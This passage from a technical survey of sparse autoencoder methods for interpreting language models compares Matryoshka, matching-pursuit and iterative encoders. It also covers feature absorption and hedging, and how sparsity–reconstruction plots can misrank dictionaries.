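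The Gated SAE soon became the older baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained it with the norm-weighted penalty in their JumpReLU comparison, but the frontier hardly moved. A better training recipe can therefore fix an obvious fault in a baseline without changing the ranking.

TopK SAEs also outperformed ReLU SAEs trained with improved methods. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small with resampling, and those on GPT-4 with Anthropic's newer penalty and gradual increase in λ. TopK did better on delta LM loss for both models, so training practice is unlikely to explain all of its advantage.

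Smaller differences between architectures are more doubtful because changes in training can have larger effects. Anthropic saw cases where training an SAE with half as many latents for twice as long changed the MSE by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK needed only about 5% fewer active latents than TopK. On Pythia-160m, the JumpReLU SAE's delta LM loss was 7% below that of the matching TopK SAE, while Karvonen's fine-tune lowers the same measure by 20% to 50% without changing the architecture.

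## Matryoshka autoencoders: giving up some reconstruction for better features

Changes to the activation function, the selection rule and the training recipe have all improved the sparsity–fidelity curve, but a worse dictionary can also produce a better curve. For example, the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues described reconstructs perfectly with one active latent per token, but it only lists every possible activation instead of breaking activations into recurring parts.

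Nobody could build this SAE, because if activations filled a 768-dimensional space evenly, reaching an FVU of 0.1 with one latent per token would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. But an ordinary SAE can use fewer latents per token by learning latents for combinations of features, which researchers call feature composition. Suppose a language model represents 10 colours and 10 shapes with 20 directions, and every token has one colour and one shape. A dictionary of those 20 directions needs two latents per token, while a dictionary of the 100 combinations, such as "red triangle", needs only one. Both reconstruct perfectly, so the combinations look better on a frontier plot, even though the language model itself uses colours and shapes.

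### Feature absorption

A similar problem arises when one feature implies another. A comma is always a punctuation mark. Suppose the language model has a direction p for punctuation and a direction c for commas, at right angles and both of length 1. The activation is p + c for a comma and p for any other punctuation mark. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both cases perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
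|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | p | p |
| Latent 1 fires on | all punctuation | all punctuation except commas |
| Direction of latent 2 | c | p + c |
| Latent 2 fires on | commas | commas |
| Active latents on a comma | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

If half of all punctuation marks are commas, merging lowers the average number of active latents per mark from 1.5 to 1. Reconstruction is no worse, so any training method that limits L0 favours the merged version. An L1 penalty favours it too, because p + c has a length of 1.41, while the two separate vectors have a total length of 2.

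The general latent no longer fires on commas, so anyone using it to find punctuation would miss them all. This failure is called feature absorption, and a linear encoder can easily produce it. If latent 1 has the encoder row p − c, its pre-activation is 1 on a full stop and 1 − 1 = 0 on a comma, but its decoder column is still p. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this mismatch between encoder and decoder as characteristic of absorption.

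Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, because more latents are available for special cases. In feature splitting, a general punctuation latent disappears completely, and only separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks remain.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, gives general latents a reason to keep firing. Early versions appeared online in December 2024, and the full paper followed in March 2025. In it, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

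$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here m is the length of a prefix, 𝓜 is the set of prefix lengths and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the lengths were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE computes its latent activations once, using BatchTopK over the whole dictionary. It then forms the five reconstructions as running totals, so latent 1 contributes to all five and latent 60,000 only to the last.

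In the comma example, suppose that the shorter prefix contains only latent 1 and the full dictionary contains both latents. These are the squared errors on a comma:

| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latent 1 alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |

Merging still frees one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss on every comma. It lowers the total loss only if the freed latent reduces the summed error by more than that elsewhere. An early position is most useful for general latents, because there they can reduce the error on many tokens in every reconstruction.

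This protection works only if a prefix boundary separates the general latent from the specific one. If both are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so merging them doesn't worsen any of them. The Gemma SAE has only four internal boundaries, and its last group contains 34,816 latents.

The researchers also tested random prefix lengths, drawing new ones for each batch, with short ones more likely, and always including the full dictionary. Random lengths spread the boundaries over the whole dictionary. In tests with 16,000 latents, they did about as well as fixed lengths on most measures but slightly worse on probing and removing spurious correlations, so the main experiments use fixed lengths.

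*HiPACE* (2026) analyses a similar case for an SAE with an L0 penalty. Once the SAE has learned the general latent, firing a specific latent adds λ to the loss and removes α² of squared error, where α is the strength of the specific feature, so the SAE should fire both latents whenever λ is below α². The argument assumes that the smallest prefix has learned the general feature on its own, which requires further conditions on the data or training.

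### The toy tree and the missing Lily

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known features. They arranged the features in a tree, where a feature could be present only if its parent was, and gave each one its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. They trained a plain and a Matryoshka SAE on this data, each with 20 latents and a ReLU. Parent latents in the plain SAE stopped firing when a child feature was present, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and the Matryoshka decoder columns matched the true directions with only slight overlap.

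The second test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a female-words latent that still fired on both names. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows the same pattern in a trained language model.

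### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main comparison used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, and the Matryoshka SAEs used the same data order and hyperparameters as the baselines. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first-letter feature | 3 | 1 |

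This is a step backwards on the frontier. Judging by how quickly FVU fell as L0 rose in the BatchTopK SAEs that Stępień and colleagues trained on the same layer, BatchTopK might need only about 30 latents to explain 70% of the variance. That difference would be larger than the roughly 5% saving in latents that BatchTopK achieved over TopK. But Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the baselines on the language model's loss, especially at higher L0, so their extra reconstruction error seems to lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions.

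The absorption test uses the first letter of a word, which researchers can label automatically. A linear classifier finds the direction in the activations that represents, say, "starts with L". The absorption rate is the share of words starting with that letter for which the letter's main latents don't fire fully and other latents compensate. This happened on about half the words with BatchTopK and one in twenty with Matryoshka.

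Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests that resemble practical uses:

- **Probing:** a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from one latent. Over 35 such tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the baselines at low L0.
- **Removing a spurious correlation:** the researchers trained a classifier on data where profession and gender went together, then switched off the latents for gender. Accuracy on profession improved more with Matryoshka SAEs than with any baseline.
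- **Erasing one concept:** switching off the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class and leave the others alone. Matryoshka SAEs also came first on this test.

In an automated test, Matryoshka latents were about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents. They also overlapped less. At the largest width tested, a smaller SAE trained on the decoder columns explained 42% of their variance for Matryoshka and 55% for BatchTopK.

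The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption is strong but narrow. It comes mainly from one language model and from first-letter features, which are general enough to fit easily into the first 2,048 latents. General features learned in a later group may be less protected from absorption. In language models trained on chess games, where researchers know what the features should include, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other kinds at an L0 up to 150 and somewhat worse above it. They also took about 50% longer to train, so at equal compute the baselines could have trained on more data.

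### How much reconstruction each gain costs

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the design in shorter runs of 200 million tokens and found a tradeoff between the language model's loss and absorption. Reducing the weight of the small prefixes brought the loss to about the level of BatchTopK but increased absorption. Using three groups instead of five also improved the loss and worsened absorption. With ten groups, absorption fell slightly, but the loss and the interpretability score got much worse. A Matryoshka SAE with a single group is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so these settings determine how far the design departs from BatchTopK.

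Most of the latents that fire on a token are among the first in the dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 fired per token, and 22 of those were among the first 2,304. So the first 6% of the dictionary accounted for about 69% of the activity.

### Feature hedging

The small prefixes mix correlated features because each one is effectively a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues found this problem in narrow SAEs and call it feature hedging.

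In one of their toy cases, a general feature appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific one on another 10%. Both have a strength of 1, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along the general feature, the mean squared error is 0.10. Tilting it to include 0.3 parts of the specific feature for each part of the general one lowers the error to 0.07. The tilted latent leaves some error on every input where it fires, but less than the untilted latent leaves when both features appear. A sparsity penalty doesn't correct the tilt, because both versions of the latent fire on the same inputs.

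This also weakens the argument in *HiPACE*, since the smallest prefix will tend to learn a mixture and not the pure general feature.

Hedging also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the style of web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links, so the "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the CSS feature. In a broader test with 64 new latents, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536. The first prefix of the Gemma Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was much worse.

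Absorption subtracts a specific feature from the encoder of a general latent, while hedging adds some of that feature to it. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel out by giving smaller prefixes less weight. They trained five-level SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level a fixed multiple of the weight of the next larger one. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on probing, feature splitting and concept erasure, and absorption stayed low. Removing spurious correlations worked better with a higher multiple, for reasons the researchers could not explain. One set of weights also can't balance the two effects for every latent, because features differ in how often they occur together.

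### When the correct features reconstruct worse

Too few active latents cause the same kind of mixing as too few latents in total. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this to argue that plots of sparsity against reconstruction are not a sound way to evaluate SAEs.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Feature A appears alone on 30% of tokens, feature B alone on 10%, both together on 40%, and neither on the other 20%. Their directions are at right angles, and both have a strength of 1. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token, which is too few for the tokens with both features.

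- **Correct dictionary (A and B):** the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the mean squared error is 0.40.
- **Mixed dictionary (A and the direction halfway between A and B):** the SAE reconstructs A alone and both together perfectly. It gets only half of B's squared length when B is alone, so the mean squared error is 0.05.

The mixed dictionary has an eighth of the error but no latent for B. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct dictionary would have no error.

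Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger version with 50 orthogonal features, about 11 of which were active on an average input. The features were randomly correlated, and each SAE had 50 latents. A BatchTopK SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features exactly. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE mixed features in every latent and had an MSE of 2.73, while an SAE that the researchers built from the correct features had an MSE of 4.88. The correct SAE would therefore rank well below the incorrect one on a frontier plot.

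Starting an SAE from the correct features does not help if L0 is too low. In a test with five features, the researchers initialised an SAE with the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, just below the true average of 2, and training moved it away from the correct features. They also proved for a two-feature case that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. Raising L0 to the right value late in training only partly corrected the features, whereas lowering it from too high a value still led to the correct ones.

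The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but *Sparse but Wrong* offers some evidence that it is higher than the values commonly used. When latents mix the same features, their decoder columns become more similar. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the main figures for Matryoshka SAEs use an L0 of 40. If the true L0 is near 200, both the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in those figures mix features, and part of BatchTopK's better reconstruction could come from mixing more.

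### What the frontier can still rank

This argument implies that the frontier is not a complete ranking of SAEs. A method that found the right features could have a worse curve than one that didn't. The Gemma results come close to a real example, because Matryoshka beats BatchTopK on almost every test of the features despite explaining less variance.

The toy model is limited evidence against the frontier because its correct SAE was built by hand and, at an L0 of 5, left out more than half of the active features. In practice, researchers compare trained SAEs, all of which are free to mix features. The experiment shows that the frontier can in principle put two trained methods in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that this happens.

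The reversal also disappears at the true L0, where the correct dictionary reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Researchers can therefore keep using the frontier by comparing methods over a wide range of L0 and giving less weight to the low end. However, this would play down results below an L0 of 100, where earlier comparisons found the clearest gaps between methods.

A language model also may not have one true L0. The toy model assumes that every feature is a fixed direction and that the SAE has a latent for each. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so it could rule out a low L0 but not identify the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the test. In GPT-2 small, a higher L0 improved probing up to a point but made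 latents harder to describe with simple token patterns.

The infinitely wide SAE also isn't a good guide to ordinary widths. Gao and colleagues found that scores on their tests of latent quality generally improved with width, while Bussmann and colleagues found that most baselines got worse on several tests between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The two groups used different tests and language models, so both findings could be true if a wider dictionary finds more features but represents the general ones less reliably.

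An SAE still needs good reconstruction, because it can't explain what the language model does with the part of the activation it leaves out, however clean its latents are. A large reconstruction deficit at a matched L0 is therefore a fault, but a deficit of two percentage points, as with Matryoshka, is weak evidence of which dictionary is better. Comparing them requires testing the features themselves.

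### Distilled cores and remaining faults

Matryoshka training doesn't make an SAE's latents reproducible. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that latents can still be redundant and can change between training runs and sparsity levels. They looked for a small core that stays useful when the rest of the SAE starts again from scratch:

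1. Take a trained Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in its smallest reconstruction affects the language model's loss, using the latent's activation and the gradient of the loss along its decoder direction.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total.
3. Copy only their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from random values.
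4. Repeat the selection on the new SAE.

After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 of about 65,000 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around this core had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs and did better at separating attributes of the same entity. At the lowest L0, their latents became much harder to interpret automatically. As a control, the researchers froze the same number of random directions, and the SAE almost stopped using them during training.

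In the main experiments, the core latents did not count towards the sparsity budget, so these SAEs had more active latents than their nominal k. A version with one budget for all latents showed similar trends. The core also depended on k, with many latents carrying over between rounds at a k of 160 or 320 but few at 20 to 80. This fits the argument that a low L0 gives less reliable features. Freezing the encoder directions guarantees only part of the consistency the researchers wanted, because a latent's threshold and decoder column can still change. Finding the core also requires training seven SAEs.

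Absorption can also be partial, where a general latent weakens but doesn't switch off. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied both forms in SAEs for images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* For example, a "tennis" latent might still fire on a picture of a tennis racket, but less strongly the more the "tennis racket" latent fires. Counting active latents would not reveal this. They found that both forms damaged the concept hierarchies in current SAEs.

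*Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the order of the latents also doesn't identify which specific latent belongs to which general one. Researchers have to work that out afterwards from which latents fire together. The paper also recounts a toy test with correlations between and within levels of a hierarchy, in which a Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct the data, while an SAE that selected its latents by matching pursuit recovered the hierarchy.

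## Matching pursuit and other multi-step encoders

Most of the encoders described so far work in a single pass, and Gao and colleagues' refinement experiment showed that this loses some accuracy. Several groups have since built encoders that work in multiple steps. These usually beat single-pass encoders on reconstruction, but it is doubtful that they learn better features.

### Learning a dictionary and using it

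An SAE has two tasks. Training has to find a good dictionary, and the encoder then has to find, for each activation, the few entries and strengths that reconstruct it best. The second task is called sparse approximation. For a dictionary D and a budget of k latents, it is

$$\min_{a}\;\|x - D\,a\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|a\|_0 \le k,\; a \ge 0$$

Finding the exact best combination of entries in a 100,000-entry dictionary is infeasible because there are too many combinations to search. A single-pass encoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and an activation function.

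An encoder can overestimate coefficients when directions overlap. For example, let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, and let the activation be x = d₁ + 2d₂ = (2.6, 1.2). An untrained encoder that is tied to the decoder and has no bias takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives coefficients of 2.6 and 2.8 instead of 1 and 2. Each coefficient includes part of the other direction's contribution, so the reconstruction is much too long and has a squared error of about 5.2.

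A trained encoder would do better, because with the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) it gets the strengths right for every mixture of d₁ and d₂. But if the dictionary also contains a third direction, (0, 1), and only that direction is present, the second row assigns d₂ a strength of 1.67, although d₂ is absent. With thousands of directions in a few hundred dimensions, no choice of rows avoids all such errors.

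*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) measured this weakness on synthetic data by comparing pairs of SAEs trained from different random seeds. In one version, the dictionaries were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but the latents that two encoders chose for the same input overlapped by only 49% (shared latents as a share of all latents chosen by either). When a stepwise search chose the latents using the same dictionaries, the overlap was 91%.

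### Gradient pursuit in place of the encoder

In their 2024 work on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a faster variant of orthogonal matching pursuit. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one direction at a time and refits the strengths of all the chosen directions after each addition. Gradient pursuit refits them approximately, using only matrix multiplications. The researchers treated its results as a practical upper bound on what any encoder could achieve with a given dictionary.

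The search can stop after any number of latents, so one decoder yields a whole curve of loss recovered against L0.

Dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better sparse reconstructions than those trained at about 10, even when the search could use only 10 latents. Training at a low L0 therefore seems to harm the dictionary itself, as *Sparse but Wrong* later argued on other grounds. Part of the effect could come from the weakly firing latents that inflate L0 in plain SAEs, since the best Gated dictionaries came from SAEs with an L0 of only 20 to 30.

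Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit improved the plain SAE much more than the Gated SAE. This difference remained after correcting the plain SAE for shrinkage. So by 2024, better single-pass encoders had already closed part of the gap to a full search.

### The matching-pursuit SAE

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, made the search part of the SAE, so that the dictionary learns to work with it. Their MP-SAE, published in June 2025, uses matching pursuit, an algorithm that Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993. It encodes an activation as follows:

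1. Subtract the decoder bias from x. The result is the initial residual r, the part that still needs explaining.
2. Take the dot product of r with every decoder column and choose the column d_j with the largest one.
3. Use that dot product as the latent's strength, and subtract its contribution from the residual:

$$z_j = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z_j\,d_j$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the residual is small enough.

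If the search chooses the same latent twice, the latent's strengths add up, so L0 can be lower than the number of steps. An MP-SAE has no encoder matrix, so it has about half the parameters of an ordinary SAE of the same width. Training minimises the squared error and passes gradients back through all the steps.

In the example, d₂ has the larger dot product, so the search chooses it first with a strength of 2.8. That leaves a residual of (0.36, −0.48). The second step chooses d₁ with a strength of 0.36:

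| | Strength of d₁ | Strength of d₂ | Squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tied single-pass encoder | 2.6 | 2.8 | 5.25 |
| Matching pursuit, one step | 0 | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Matching pursuit has a much lower error than the tied encoder, but the strengths it assigns are still wrong. The first step includes part of d₁'s contribution in d₂'s strength, and later steps do not refit that strength. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits it and gets both strengths right.

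When decoder columns have length 1, each step of matching pursuit leaves a residual perpendicular to the column just chosen, because the step removes the residual's entire component along that column. Each step also lowers the squared error by exactly z_j², so the error never rises. In the example, the second step lowers it from 0.36 to 0.36 − 0.36² ≈ 0.23. If columns are shorter than 1, the residual is no longer exactly perpendicular, but the error still cannot rise.

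The 1993 paper also shows that with enough steps, the error falls to the lowest value possible with the dictionary. The published MP-SAE algorithm can stall before then because it chooses the column with the largest signed dot product, while the original algorithm compares absolute sizes. In the example, the dot products after two steps are 0 for d₁ and −0.29 for d₂, so the MP-SAE chooses d₁ with a strength of 0 and makes no more progress. The original algorithm would reduce the strength of d₂ and bring the error down to 0.15. Such stalls should be rare in a wide dictionary, because some column nearly always points roughly along the residual.

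The MP-SAE's error never rises as it adds active latents, so a researcher can choose how many to use after training. Costa and colleagues compared an MP-SAE with a TopK SAE, both trained at an L0 of 100, on a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories. Beyond 100 active latents, the TopK SAE's error rose sharply, while the MP-SAE's kept falling. Early in training, however, the MP-SAE's error levelled off as it added latents, so the extra steps help only once the dictionary is good.

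### Results on toy data and images

The MP-SAE was designed for hierarchies of concepts in which a general concept and its special cases have perpendicular directions, but the special cases may overlap with each other. Costa and colleagues tested it on the kind of synthetic tree that Bussmann and colleagues had used for Matryoshka SAEs, with 20 features in 20 dimensions. They varied the correlation between features at the same level from 0 to 0.9.

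The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this, but made related features point away from each other. The MP-SAE recovered every feature and strength at correlations of 0 and 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the similarities, and at 0.9 all the methods did badly.

This was a favourable test for the MP-SAE. The data had the structure it was designed for, no noise, and no more features than dimensions. The other SAEs had to meet an average L0 of 1.36, but the MP-SAE could keep selecting features until its residual was almost zero.

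For images, the researchers trained SAEs on the final layers of the vision models SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. Each dictionary was 25 times as wide as the activations, and the DINOv2 SAEs were trained on about 17 billion activation vectors. The MP-SAE improved the frontier on all four models, explaining more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at similar sparsity. However, each data point comes from a single training run, and the comparison leaves out JumpReLU.

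*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, does include JumpReLU, but it uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 latents, the MP-SAE had the best reconstruction at every sparsity level, despite having half as many parameters. When the group fixed k at 10 and widened the dictionary, the MP-SAE kept improving after the others levelled off. It tended to select latents that looked like whole digits in its first steps, then added individual pen strokes in later ones.

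The latents in an MP-SAE dictionary overlap with one another more than those in other SAEs, but the latents chosen for any one input overlap less. A single-pass encoder tends to fire several similar latents at once because they all have large dot products with the input. Matching pursuit subtracts the first latent's contribution before choosing the next, so similar latents then have only small dot products with what remains.

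Costa and colleagues also looked for latents that respond to both images and text. They trained SAEs with k = 5 on embeddings of captioned photographs from four models that place images and text in a shared space. Most latents in ordinary SAEs responded almost entirely to one or the other, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. They attribute this to early steps removing what is specific to images or text, which leaves shared content for later steps. But latents that only fit leftover error might also fire on both, so this result alone does not show that the latents represent shared concepts. Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and non-linear structure and do not claim that it is a better SAE in general.

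### The cost and the results on Gemma

Each step of matching pursuit takes as much computation as the whole encoder of an ordinary SAE, and the steps must run one after another, which is inefficient on GPUs. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, on 300 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs took about 2 hours to train. An MP-SAE took around 24 hours with a cap on the number of steps, and could easily take over 100 without one. A version with exactly 85 steps per token trained more than three times as fast as the version with a variable number of steps, and it reconstructed slightly better.

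At L0 values of 85 and 265, the MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. However, they did clearly worse when Chanin used one or 16 latents to classify texts on more than 140 datasets. They also had much more feature absorption than ordinary SAEs, although they were designed to handle hierarchies. Chanin did not consider the comparison rigorous and did not recommend MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work.

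The earlier comma example suggests why matching pursuit encourages absorption. With the merged dictionary, matching pursuit first selects the comma latent, p + c, and subtracts it. This leaves no residual, so the punctuation latent stays off. A single-pass SAE has to learn a special encoder row to get the same result. In the synthetic tree, the MP-SAE gained little from merging because it could use as many steps as it needed.

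Matching pursuit can also make training more efficient. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a method that builds a dictionary from actual activations, going through a dataset and adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst with the existing dictionary. Training takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs, so a single consumer GPU was enough to build dictionaries for Llama-3.1 70B and 405B. Reconstruction was generally worse than with SAEs, though similar on some models.

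### Can an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues objected to strong search methods in 2023. A language model's layers compute simple functions of their input, and an SAE encoder resembles one of its MLP layers. If only an iterative search can detect a feature, the language model probably can't detect it either. A weak encoder would then be an advantage, because it limits the dictionary to features the language model could use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues considered this an important open question and did not train SAEs with stronger encoders.

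Costa and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Other researchers have found signs of features that no single linear map can detect, and ordinary SAEs would miss these. A language model also has many layers, so it could in principle extract a feature in several steps. The disagreement therefore depends on whether language models use such features, which is hard to test without knowing what their features are.

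Synthetic data can answer the narrower question of whether a strong encoder finds known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, many belong to hierarchies, and an average of 34 are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

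The researchers trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Besides variance explained, they measured how closely the decoder columns matched the true directions and how accurately each latent detected its best-matching feature. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but recovered the features best, with a detection F1 score of up to about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well. The overall pattern persisted when the researchers changed the correlations, firing rates and hierarchy depth.

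They then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance. The MP-SAEs explained more, but they recovered the features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that MP-SAEs fit the interference between features instead of the features.

A plausible reason is geometric. The best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the squared length of a random residual in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. A search that repeatedly chooses a direction and subtracts its contribution can shrink the residual a little at every step, even if none of the chosen directions corresponds to a real feature.

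This result supports the practical side of the objection. A stronger encoder can improve the frontier while learning worse features, and the Gemma experiment showed the same pattern, with better reconstruction and worse probing. But the benchmark doesn't rule out that language models have features only a search could find. Its own features are all linear by design, and linear classifiers trained with the correct labels detected them with an average F1 of 0.97, which left nothing extra for a strong encoder to find.

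The amount of overlap is also uncertain. The researchers estimate that the standard benchmark has about as much overlap as one billion features would cause in Gemma 2 2B. If Gemma has far fewer features, an MP-SAE has less interference to exploit.

### Iterative encoders in 2026

Instead of choosing latents one by one, an encoder can estimate all of them at once and then correct the estimate. In May 2026, Nelson and colleagues published an SAE that does this in five passes, based on a 2010 method called LISTA (learned iterative soft-thresholding):

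$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(S\,z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0$$

AbsTopK keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, so latents can be negative. The first pass is an ordinary encoder. In later passes, the learned matrix S lets each active latent adjust the others, mainly to remove the overlap between them. In the two-direction example, an S set by hand to subtract the overlap would change the first estimates from 2.6 and 2.8 to 0.36 and 0.72. This overshoots the true values of 1 and 2, but further passes approach them. A learned S can reach them in fewer passes.

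The researchers wanted SAEs that learn the same dictionary and choose the same latents in every training run. They therefore added a penalty on overlap between directions likely to be active together. These are their results with 4,096 latents, where the last two columns compare training runs with different random seeds:

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of chosen latents |
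|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 11% |
| | One pass with penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 49% |
| | Five passes with penalty | 0.001 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| | One pass with penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| | Five passes with penalty | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.84 | 52% |
| | One pass with penalty | 0.237 | 0.85 | 59% |
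| | Five passes with penalty | 0.191 | 0.81 | 36% |

The synthetic result is nearly perfect, but the conditions were ideal, with no noise and exactly as many SAE latents as features. TopK was also at a disadvantage because about half of the strengths were negative.

On real activations, the five-pass SAE's error was 11% to 12% lower than TopK's at k = 40, but its training runs agreed less with each other than those of either single-pass SAE did. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to optimisation, not the encoder's design. Extra parameters may explain some of the lower error. If S is a full matrix, as in the 2010 method, it has more than five times as many entries as the encoder matrix.

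The extra passes also lowered Pythia's loss with reconstructions in place, from 3.97 with TopK to 3.91. In a test of finding known concepts with a few latents, the two SAEs scored almost the same (0.908 and 0.909). The five-pass SAE did worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, scoring 0.29 against TopK's 0.38. That test sets latents to zero, which may favour TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means "absent".

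SynthSAEBench also led to an iterative encoder. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to improve the benchmark scores. Claude found the 2010 paper on its own and combined that paper's method with a Matryoshka SAE. Together with several training changes, this raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, the level of the linear classifiers. The average similarity between latents and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A decoder trained with the true feature activations reached only about 0.87, so little room for improvement remained at that width.

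These gains come from all the changes together, so we can't tell from them how much the encoder contributed. But an SAE with a multi-step encoder can recover features well, at least when the number of steps is small. With more than three passes, the SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well.

Chanin suspected that Claude had tuned the SAE too closely to one synthetic dataset. In early tests on language models, the setting that worked best on the benchmark seemed to break the SAE. Weaker corrections had no effect that Chanin could distinguish from noise. Testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute.

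## How reporting conventions for the comparison became standardized

In 2023, researchers had no common plot for comparing SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity coefficient λ on Pythia models and reported unexplained variance and perplexity. Bricken and colleagues varied λ on their own one-layer transformer and reported loss recovered. Researchers could not plot the two sets of results together because the studies used different language models, sites, SAE widths and fidelity measures.

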